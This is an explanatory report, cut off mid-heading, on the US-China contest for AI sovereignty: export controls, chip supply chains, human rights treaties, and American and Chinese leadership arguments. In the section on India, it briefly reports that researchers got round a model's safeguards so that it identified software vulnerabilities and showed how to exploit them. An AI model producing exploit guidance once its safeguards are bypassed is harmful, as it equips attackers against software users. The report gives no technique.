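# The US-China contest for AI sovereignty, and what it means for global power and human rights

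## Technological sovereignty, primacy and how the AI race came to be declared

The United States and China are the two leading producers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a matter of national security and global standing. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China and promotes American systems abroad. China spends heavily on making its own chips, and its companies publish many of their models for anyone to download. Officials and company heads often describe this competition as a race. Most other countries buy from the United States, China or both, and their governments have begun to ask what happens if a supplier stops selling to them.

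### Sovereignty and primacy

Technological sovereignty is a state's ability to obtain, build and run the technologies it depends on without another state being able to cut it off. It does not require making everything at home. A country can import a part with little risk if it can switch among five suppliers, but the risk is high if it has only one supplier and that supplier needs nothing from it in return. Edler, Blind and colleagues (2023), in *Technology sovereignty as an emerging frame for innovation policy*, treat sovereignty as a means to other ends, chiefly competitiveness and the capacity to change how an economy works. They place it between naive globalism, which overlooks the risks of relying on others, and near-autarky, which overlooks the cost of duplicating what others already make.

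AI sovereignty is technological sovereignty applied to AI. Clancy and Naugle (2026), who both work at American national-security laboratories, define it in *AI Sovereignty* as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI, including data, skilled people, natural resources, data centres, and the training and hosting of models. They compare it to air power, where a state may buy foreign fighter jets and fly them well but still depends on the seller if it cannot design and build them.

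Clancy and Naugle give power and sovereignty separate numbers. A country's power in AI is the total computing capacity it can use, together with the number of frontier models (the most capable models existing at a given time) it can call on, wherever these come from. Its sovereignty is a fraction between 0 and 1:

sovereignty in computing = capacity under national control ÷ total capacity in use

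A second fraction of the same form covers frontier models. In a hypothetical example for computing capacity, a country that uses 10 units and controls 1 scores 0.1, while a country that uses 2 units and controls both scores 1. The first country has five times the computing capacity but a tenth of the sovereignty score. Clancy and Naugle call the measure notional, and the score depends heavily on what counts as "under national control". A domestic data centre with imported chips will keep running if the seller stops shipping them, but its owner cannot expand it or, after some years, replace chips that wear out.

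Other writers count rules as part of AI sovereignty. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) lists data, computing, models and norms. The norms are the laws and safety standards under which AI operates. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "sovereignty" in AI policy to two earlier uses in the fight over the internet. China's "cyber sovereignty", set out in a 2010 government white paper, gave sovereignty to the state and was accompanied by filtering at the border and the exclusion of Google and Facebook. In Europe, "digital sovereignty" came to cover choice and agency for society as a whole, so people in Beijing and Brussels may want quite different things when they use the word.

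A state has primacy when its military, economic and rule-setting power exceeds that of any rival. In principle many countries could be safe from a cut-off at once, but only one can hold primacy. A leading state can still depend on others. American companies lead AI chip design but rely on factories in Taiwan to make most of the advanced ones. When China put export controls on rare earths in 2025, supplies to the United States fell.

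### A country that rents its AI

India's experience in June 2026 showed how much AI a country can have and still lack sovereignty over it. The country was the second-largest market for Anthropic, an American AI company, and India's biggest IT firm, Tata Consultancy Services, had just announced a deal that included 50,000 licences for its staff. Banks and security firms were building products on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

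On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government order suspending access to both models for every foreign national, inside the United States or out. To comply, it disabled the two models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order came after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them. Although the cause had nothing to do with India, an Indian security executive complained in Das and Aryan (2026), *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*, that companies would have to go back to older tools and manual code review, so fixing a flaw would again take weeks instead of hours. The executive runs a security business and may have overstated the loss. Within two days, Indians were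 debating proposals for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year (about $5 billion) to build AI at home, Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

The interruption was short. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, and Anthropic's other models had stayed available throughout. But Fable 5 returned with new filters that block more cybersecurity work, and selected American organisations had regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, ahead of foreign customers, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). American users had lost the models too, but their own government had made that decision and could reverse it. The Indian government could only raise the matter through diplomats, which a senior official told Das and Aryan it would do. A country that also rents its chips, by running its work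 in foreign-owned data centres, gives someone else a second way to cut off its access to AI.

### The AI stack

Models sit near the top of what policy writers call the AI stack, the layers AI depends on. At the bottom are minerals and electricity. Chips come next. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train large models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and TSMC needs lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the finest circuits. Data centres house the chips by the tens of thousands and supply compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Developers combine compute with data and skilled engineers to produce a model, and other companies build the model into applications and devices, from office software to street cameras. A chokepoint is a stage with so few suppliers that one state can block others by restricting it. Tanner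 and colleagues find chokepoints in nearly every layer and conclude that almost no country can control the whole stack. The Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels produced the study together. Both take donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have an interest in other countries continuing to buy from them. Tanner and colleagues state that no donation influenced the findings.

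How quickly a cut-off does harm depends on which layer of AI technology it affects. A supplier can withdraw a hosted model in an evening, while chips already delivered keep working for years. If a model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published its trained parameters, anyone who has downloaded it and has the hardware can keep running it, and no government can recall it. This is a large part of why Chinese open-weight models appeal to countries in India's position.

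### The rights at stake

Sovereignty belongs to states and human rights belong to individuals, so a government can gain control over its AI while its people lose protection from it. Tanner and colleagues warn that the language of sovereignty can be used to justify putting security agencies in charge of surveillance, censorship and networks, especially where democratic checks are weak.

The rights that AI affects most directly appear in two United Nations texts. The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a common standard, without the force of a treaty. In 1966 it adopted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which came into force in 1976 and made much of the Declaration binding on the states that ratify it.

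| Right | Declaration | Covenant | Where AI touches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Article 12 | Article 17 | Facial recognition, location tracking, the joining up of personal records |
| Expression | Article 19 | Article 19 | Automatic filtering and removal of what people write |
| Peaceful assembly | Article 20 | Article 21 | Identifying people in a crowd or at a protest |
| Non-discrimination | Articles 2 and 7 | Articles 2 and 26 | Profiling by ethnicity or religion; higher error rates for some groups |
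| Fair trial | Articles 10 and 11 | Article 14 | Machine-made evidence or risk scores that a defendant cannot examine |

These rights have limits, and most disputes about surveillance are about where those limits lie. The Covenant prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy. It allows restrictions on expression and assembly if they have a basis in law and are necessary for a listed purpose, such as national security or public order. A police camera that recognises faces therefore does not in itself breach the Covenant. A court or a UN committee would ask what law authorises it, what it is for, whether something less intrusive would work, and who can challenge its use.

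China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. Signing commits a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose, a much weaker duty than carrying it out, and mainland China does not undergo the regular reviews required of ratifying states. Hong Kong and Macau do, because the Covenant applied there before their return to China. The United States ratified in 1992, but with a declaration that keeps individuals from suing on the Covenant directly in American courts, and American governments have long maintained that it does not bind them outside US territory. China ratified the companion covenant on economic, social and cultural rights in 2001, while the United States has signed but not ratified it.

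Neither treaty binds companies directly, although companies make and sell most of these systems. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed without a vote in 2011, do address companies' conduct. Under the Principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by business, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, and victims should have access to a remedy. A company's responsibility extends to harms linked to its products through its business relationships, so a firm that sells cameras, chips or models to a police force should look into how the force will use them. No court enforces the Principles themselves. They matter mainly as a standard for judging companies' conduct, used by investors and campaigners and in some national laws.

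### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 summits

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a New Generation AI Development Plan that aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to that year. Transformer takes part in this debate, and its main funder also paid for think-tank work that helped shape US policy.

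In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". The commission asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on sales of chipmaking equipment.

In October 2022 the Biden administration introduced export controls that required a government licence to sell China advanced chips or the machines that make them. The following month the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which drew wide public attention to AI.

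On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American reasoning models of the time. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a single day.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. An executive order the same month created a programme to export American AI in complete packages, from chips to models. Transformer documents how technology companies had already spent years pressing the idea of a race on Washington.

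Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed on a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026) found in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that the two governments understood this phrase differently. The White House presented the outcome as a set of deals, and Beijing as a doctrine.

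Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in late September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Trump prefers that term because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). American official papers therefore now use it for AI in general, not only for the hypothetical systems far beyond human ability that researchers call superintelligence. As the summit closed, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

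On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, despite Chinese objections. Three days later the two presidents met in Shenzhen. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and to keep AI "under human control" (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The presidents expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

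## The case for American leadership

American arguments for leading in AI mostly rest on the same four steps, although the people who hold them seldom set them out in order:

1. Advanced AI will give whoever has it far more military and economic power than anyone without it.
2. A country that gets ahead early can stay ahead.
3. The Chinese Communist Party would use a lead against free societies and against its own people.
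4. So the United States and its allies must get ahead and stay there.

Each step in the case for American leadership has milder and stronger versions. In 2021 the national security commission chaired by Eric Schmidt took a fairly mild line, warning that China could overtake the United States in AI within ten years and calling for American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a separate body that can only advise Congress, went much further. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI and data-centre companies, and their orders would get the priority that the Pentagon reserves for its most urgent programmes. By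 comparing AGI with the atomic bomb, the commission treated it as something a country must acquire before its rival does.

### How much power, and for how long

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a much stronger claim about power in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024).

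Aschenbrenner starts with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting, even though Iraq had had plenty of time to dig in. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the difference to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would open a gap as wide as the one in 1991. He thinks such a lead might even defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines and robot factories could produce interceptors by the thousand.

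The Gulf War shows the effect of a gap that size, but it isn't evidence that AI would create one. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that unknown frictions could slow things down. Armies also have to test and mass-produce new weapons, which takes time even if AI can design them quickly.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shares the expectation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 100 million inhabitants, 10 million of whom work on each of several tasks, including military strategy, drone manufacture and weapons research. He suggests that a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. The numbers are illustrative.

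Experience so far is narrower. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find security holes in software and combine them into attacks. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had the first chance to exploit such holes. This is a company's account of its own product, but it gives a concrete reason why a lead of even a few months might matter, since the defenders could patch holes before anyone else had the tool.

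A lead in AI may last because AI helps to build better AI. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) warns of a "runaway advantage", in which each generation of models designs and trains the next and the leader pulls further away. Anthropic adds that an advantage in chips also becomes an advantage in training methods, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and a company with more compute can run more of them.

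The lead in models has not followed this pattern yet. In May 2026 Anthropic put it at several months or more, and thought 12 to 24 months was possible by 2028 if Washington acted. Chinese companies were smuggling chips, renting banned ones in data centres abroad and practising distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower that can cheaply copy some of each new model's abilities does not fall steadily behind, whatever the leader's advantage in chips. DeepSeek's R1 had already raised doubts in January 2025 about whether an advantage in chips secures the lead. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that R1 made chip controls more important. He reasoned that companies put the savings from cheaper training into smarter models, so the number of chips still decides who leads.

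Aschenbrenner was more concerned with protecting America's lead in methods, which Chinese spies could steal from badly guarded laboratories, than with its lead in chips. In 2024 he thought there was a reasonable chance that China would make adequate chips at large scale within a few years. He also thought it could outbuild the United States in electricity, having added roughly as much capacity in a decade as America has in total. If he was right, denying China chips will delay it less than Anthropic hopes, and security at American companies matters more.

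### Why a Chinese lead in particular

Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei fears that AI will remove this limit. Armed drones would not refuse to fire on a crowd, and software that could read a whole country's communications could list everyone who disagrees with the government. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest danger because China combines AI second only to America's with an autocratic government and a working surveillance state, which it has already used against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the region of Xinjiang. Aschenbrenner goes further, arguing that past dictatorships all eventually ended, but one with perfectly obedient robot police might not, since it would no longer have to fear coups or uprisings.

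There is better evidence about what a Chinese lead in AI would mean inside China than abroad. Researchers and journalists have documented the surveillance in Xinjiang at length. The idea that Beijing would use superior AI to subdue other countries is an inference, drawn partly from its claim to Taiwan. Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, but he thinks the stakes are too high to wait and find out.

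Even if a Chinese lead would be bad, an American one would not necessarily be good. Amodei lists democracies second among the dangers, ahead of smaller autocracies, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get round the safeguards that keep its army and spies from turning on its own citizens. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those "which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Aschenbrenner defends democracy more modestly than his tone suggests, saying he does not know which values are right and so prefers political systems that can correct their mistakes.

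### What the lead is for

A race to powerful AI could be dangerous if companies cut corners on safety. Advocates of American leadership answer that developers can be cautious only if they have a lead. Aschenbrenner imagines developers needing six months, at a critical moment, to make sure they can control systems much smarter than they are. They could take that time if they led by two years, but would press on if they led by only two months. Amodei made the same point to the newsletter ChinaTalk, saying that if the two countries are neck and neck, it will be rational for each to keep pushing. He writes elsewhere of a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully.

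Nothing obliges the country that is ahead to use its lead to slow down. Amodei wants legislation to bind companies in democratic countries so that they do not use that lead to race one another, but he concedes that American policymakers have largely rejected even the milder measures he has proposed. At the September summit, Trump ruled out slowing down, and he does not seem to be building a lead in order to slow down later.

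In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei set out a plan for using the lead abroad, which he called the entente strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the two levers this would give the coalition: "robust military superiority" and an offer to share the benefits of AI with more and more countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy". Under the plan, even rivals would eventually do better by taking the offer than by competing.

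In his more detailed 2026 version, members would share chips freely, defend one another and refuse to use AI for repression, and countries that are not natural allies could join if they met the standards. Aschenbrenner's model is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology if they accepted limits on weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, makes a practical case for a coalition. It argues that no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, but that together democracies could pool land, power, capital and suppliers.

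Both plans require the leader to do more than hold a lead. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes a cruder view, that American values would spread on their own once American technology was far enough ahead. Amodei evidently doubts this, since he makes rejecting repression a condition of membership.

Pax Silica, the coalition that Washington has actually assembled, is not limited to democracies. Kazakhstan joined in June 2026, bringing large reserves of critical minerals. Members get access to shared investment in AI projects, according to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, and an American official summed up the message to governments as "you can't have it both ways". Washington has also not always been a dependable supplier. In May Anthropic urged it to lock in American AI infrastructure around the world, but in June a government order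 cut foreign customers off from Anthropic's best models.

### Deny or sell

People who accept the four steps disagree about who should be allowed to buy American chips. The White House's Action Plan includes both sides' policies, exporting the full AI stack to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" and denying compute to adversaries. To keep compute from adversaries, it proposes checking where chips are located, controlling the components of chipmaking machines as well as the machines, and using tariffs against allies that sell adversaries what America will not.

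When the plan came out, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that its export drive might include Nvidia's H20, a chip below the top tier. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It is weak for training large models but excellent at running them once trained.

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser and one of the plan's three signatories, said on a podcast quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), "I would define winning as the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack." The Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* reported his remarks in Pittsburgh that if American companies have 80% of the AI market in five years, "it means we won", and if the Chinese company Huawei has 80%, something has gone badly wrong. MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race* reported that on another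 occasion he applied the 80% figure to the world's compute. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, agreed that "the metric is market share" in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), though how to calculate that share remains a problem.

The case for selling American chips abroad is that engineers write software for the chips they learn to use, so each new customer makes the platform more useful to the next. On this view, a country that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, and its engineers will then improve Huawei's platform. Sacks therefore opposed President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to much of the world. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in 2025. But in Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*, Sacks accepted that there were "good arguments" for keeping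 leading-edge chips from China. The Lexington Institute, in *Global Dominance for U.S. AI Tech Stack is a National Security Goal*, supported letting Nvidia sell its second-, third- or fourth-best chips in China to take customers from Huawei there.

Suppose Nvidia offers a Chinese company 100,000 chips that are a generation old. Amodei would object that the chips would help train and run Chinese models, which would shrink the American lead. Those who focus on market share would favor the sale because it would take business from Huawei. Both effects are real, and both sides want America to stay ahead. They disagree over whether AI is more like nuclear weapons, where a country loses its lead by sharing the technology, or operating systems, where a company loses its lead by failing to sell.

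Amodei rejects the second comparison. He likens chip sales to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" and then boasting that Boeing made the casings. But his position depends heavily on timing. He thinks the critical period for building powerful AI very likely falls within the next several years, while China still cannot make frontier chips in quantity. If so, chips sold now do immediate harm, and Huawei's market share in 2040 hardly matters. If AI takes decades to shift the balance of power between states, Chinese chipmakers will have those decades to improve, with a home market that American law protected for them.

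Anthropic names four fronts in the competition: the ability of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic upheaval. It considers ability the most important, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster and selling them cheaply around the world. So it would deny chips to China and promote American AI nearly everywhere else. It still disagrees with Sacks about selling older chips to China and how tightly to police sales to third countries. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a race with a finish line, which Sacks's five-year test more or less assumes.

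The two aims also lead to different views of regulation. People focused on market share tend to see safety rules as helping competitors, and the Action Plan's first recommendation is to remove "red tape". In *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, Bove (2026) reported Sacks's worry that gloom about AI at home could lose America the contest. Amodei wants compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models, with a government power to block their release, and he thinks a lead over China makes this feasible.

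Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shares Sacks's policy, at least in part, but not the premise behind it. Sacks wants to sell because he thinks coming first matters so much. Huang told CNN that it "does not matter" whether China or the United States gets there first, a remark that drew an angry reply in the Washington Examiner's opinion column *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race*.

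### Who profits, and who is building it

Nvidia makes money by selling chips, while Anthropic would benefit from chip controls and a ban on distillation because they would weaken its Chinese competitors. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Aschenbrenner went on to found an AI investment fund managing over $1.5 billion, according to an Aalborg University note for students reading *Situational Awareness*. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as a warning delivered "from a podium built out of venture capital", and The Decoder reported that critics accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition.

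Amodei's best reply is that he also asks for rules that would cost his own company money, such as compulsory testing, which could delay or block Anthropic's products. He points out that the two state transparency laws Anthropic backed in 2025, in California and New York, exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, in response to the suspicion that large companies like regulation because it crushes small ones. He also lists AI companies as possible tyrants, after non-democratic countries with large data centres, and calls it "somewhat awkward" to say so as the head of an AI company.

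This answers the charge that the warnings are only a sales pitch. The answer is weaker for chip controls, which fit both Anthropic's stated principles and its commercial interest. That interest does not make its claims false, and outsiders can check some of them, such as how many chips Huawei makes. Nobody can yet check a forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead in 2028, so the forecaster's interest is most relevant there. The same caution applies to Sacks's side, which assumes that a country refused American chips will buy Huawei's in comparable numbers.

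The other objection is that the companies warning about AI are also building it. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, raised a version of this at the council's *CEO Speaker Series* when he asked Amodei what he would say to a cynic who thought Anthropic's mission was all marketing.

Amodei makes this case most fully in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, the autocracies would continue, and he sees no way to persuade them to stop. He therefore proposes slowing the autocracies by denying them chips, and using the time gained to build carefully.

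For a single company this argument is hard to refute, since one more abstainer would change little. But any competitor can reason the same way, including a Chinese company that doesn't want America to get there first, and if they all do, the race continues even though everyone regrets it. The argument therefore depends on the claim that China would never agree to stop or could not be held to an agreement. Amodei makes this claim confidently, citing the value of the prize and the lack of any means of enforcement. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark criticizes the entente strategy on different grounds. He argues that winning is only worth something if the winner can control what it has built, and he would no more take AI companies' word for that than the tobacco industry's word on cigarettes. Amodei acknowledges the difficulty, writing that taking the time to build AI safely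 is in "genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead.

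## China's case for self-reliance

Amodei's coalition of democracies would keep advanced chips out of China. Chinese leaders cite such policies as the reason China must make its own chips. They also argue that every state may govern technology on its own territory, and that another country's security policy should not override poorer countries' right to develop. Officials have built this case from the 2017 AI plan through Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

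### What dependence has cost China

Beijing's AI ambitions predate the American controls. In its 2017 plan, the State Council called AI a new focus of international competition. It wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The industry passed that mark five years early, reaching 1.2 trillion yuan (about $177 billion) in 2025, according to The Independent (Uganda)'s *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), a reprint from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Officials decide which companies count as "core", so outsiders can't easily check the figure.

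China wanted technological self-reliance before the US imposed export controls, but the controls gave Beijing its best evidence for the policy. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken sanctions on Iran and then misled American officials. Within a month ZTE had halted its main operations, and it recovered only because Trump intervened and it paid a $1 billion fine. That May, Xi told a meeting of scientists that China could not get core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. The 2022 chip controls put every Chinese AI company in a position similar to ZTE's.

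The 2021 Five-Year Plan, drafted before those controls, treated chips as one part of industrial upgrading, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments published at Stanford. The next plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, focuses much more on bottlenecks. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government promises "unconventional measures" to secure breakthroughs along the whole supply chain for chips, machine tools, scientific instruments and basic software. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who also wrote for DigiChina, counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the 2021 plan.

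The latest evidence for the official view came in November 2026. Chinese AI companies had been getting round the controls by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, mostly in South-East Asia. On 16 November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips shipped to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Within weeks the Chinese developer Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Its rival Moonshot AI warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, as The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reported in December.

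A decision in Washington had delayed Chinese companies' products, much as Xi would have predicted. But the delays show that self-reliance is still some way off. Insiders at the companies told reporters that Chinese chipmakers could not meet demand, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the new restrictions, "It sets everyone back in China."

### What "controllable" means

The official phrase for self-reliance pairs it with "self-strengthening". The government wants China to be able to carry on if foreigners stop selling to it, which is close to the definition of technological sovereignty. Self-reliance does not mean closing the country. In the same Five-Year Plan, the government promises to make foreign investment easier and to open Chinese science programmes to researchers abroad.

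Official Chinese phrases use the word "controllable" in two senses. "Independent and controllable" hardware and software is about supply, meaning systems that no foreign company or government can switch off. "Safe, reliable, and controllable" AI is mostly about how systems behave and who answers for them. That wording comes from the State Council's August 2025 policy on spreading AI through the economy, as translated in CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that *anquan*, the Chinese word for "safe", covers both safety from accidents and security against deliberate harm. The phrase can therefore apply both to preventing factory robots from injuring people and to preventing chatbots from criticising the Communist Party.

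In Shanghai, Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control", according to *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). Few safety researchers would dispute those aims. In China, however, officials usually exercise that control, and since 2023 they have also required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

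Xi argues that sovereignty means no government should decide for others how they may develop AI. In October 2023 he proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative under which all countries, whatever their size or political system, would have equal rights to develop and use AI. Companies selling AI abroad would respect the buying country's sovereignty and laws. The initiative also opposed exclusive blocs and "unilateral coercive measures", by which Beijing mainly means American sanctions and export controls.

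Chinese officials made the same complaint about the November chip rule. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Beijing uses "long-arm jurisdiction" to mean applying American law to dealings between China and other countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and threatened countermeasures.

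The principle that each state may govern its own technology supports Beijing's case less than its officials suggest, because it also allows the United States to decide who buys American chips. China has a stronger complaint against US rules that cover goods made elsewhere, including some chips that foreign factories make with American equipment. But Beijing has drafted its own export controls on AI technology, and in the Manus case it applied its security law to a company based in Singapore.

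### Development as a right

Xi warned in Shanghai against "creating new historical injustice in AI". The phrase draws on a doctrine that the Chinese government set out in a 1991 white paper on human rights, which named the right to subsistence as the most important. Later papers added the right to development and called the two rights "primary" and "basic". The government argues that people who are hungry, sick or illiterate can make little use of free speech or a fair trial. It concludes that a poor country should deal with poverty first, while keeping the public order that growth needs, and widen civil liberties as conditions allow.

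A Chinese official who sees development as a human right can describe a chip ban as a violation of human rights, because it holds back the development of 1.4 billion people. The argument has some backing at the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted a Declaration on the Right to Development in 1986, with the United States casting the only vote against it. China can also point out that nearly 800 million of its people left extreme poverty in four decades, by the World Bank's measure, and that average life expectancy now exceeds 79 years.

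The UN texts do not support the ranking, however. Under the 1986 declaration, the individual is the "central subject" of development and all human rights are indivisible. At a 1993 world conference in Vienna, governments including China's agreed that nobody may use a lack of development to justify curtailing other internationally recognised rights.

Critics of the doctrine usually object that it lets the state judge itself. The Communist Party decides what development requires, which liberties can wait, and for how long. No opposition party, independent court or free newspaper can overrule it. At the start of the new Five-Year Plan, the government reviews the previous plan and says it accomplished the main objectives "with success". It also admits to weak consumer demand and pressure on jobs and incomes. But these are national totals and averages, which can improve while the state locks up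 members of a minority.

In *Development as Freedom*, the economist Amartya Sen rejected the idea that liberty can wait. During the famine of 1958 to 1961, in which tens of millions of Chinese people died, local officials reported inflated harvests and no newspaper could contradict them. Sen argued that a free press and elections would have forced the government to act sooner. If so, civil liberties help protect subsistence, and a government that postpones them puts both at risk.

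Chinese officials reply that Western governments raise rights selectively and neglect economic ones. The criticism is fair in the case of the United States, which has never ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, but it doesn't give Chinese citizens a way to challenge their own government's decisions. That lack of recourse matters for AI because the Five-Year Plan includes AI for "public security management" alongside AI tutors and health assistants. Under the doctrine, officials can count a surveillance system as a contribution to development, and the people being watched have no independent body they can ask to review that claim.

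### Making Chinese chips the cheaper choice

Most Chinese engineers know Nvidia's chips and software best, so a company that switches to a Chinese supplier loses time and performance. The government has tried to offset this with money. Charles Sun of Yale writes in DigiChina that the finance ministry proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper when public bodies compare bids. A Chinese supplier could then charge up to 25% more and still match a foreign bid. Sun adds that energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips.

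These incentives reach well beyond government offices. Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, adapted its models to chips from Huawei and another Chinese maker, Cambricon, because public contracts had come to require it in practice. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China also sees an effort to get more out of the chips the country already has. Local governments and state companies built scattered data centres that often stand idle, and planners now want to pool them in a national network that sends work wherever there is spare capacity. She thinks the state can do more here than in chipmaking, where the remaining problems are in engineering.

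Beijing has also directly discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips. In July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China. The news site Semafor reported that the government banned imports of some Nvidia chips in May 2026, although Huang had just joined Trump's trip to Beijing.

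The ban weakens the American argument that selling China older chips keeps Huawei from winning customers, because a government determined to replace Nvidia can refuse the chips. Chinese companies have not shared that determination. Despite Beijing's appeals, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. It is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers only because of Washington's November rule.

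### The Manus decision

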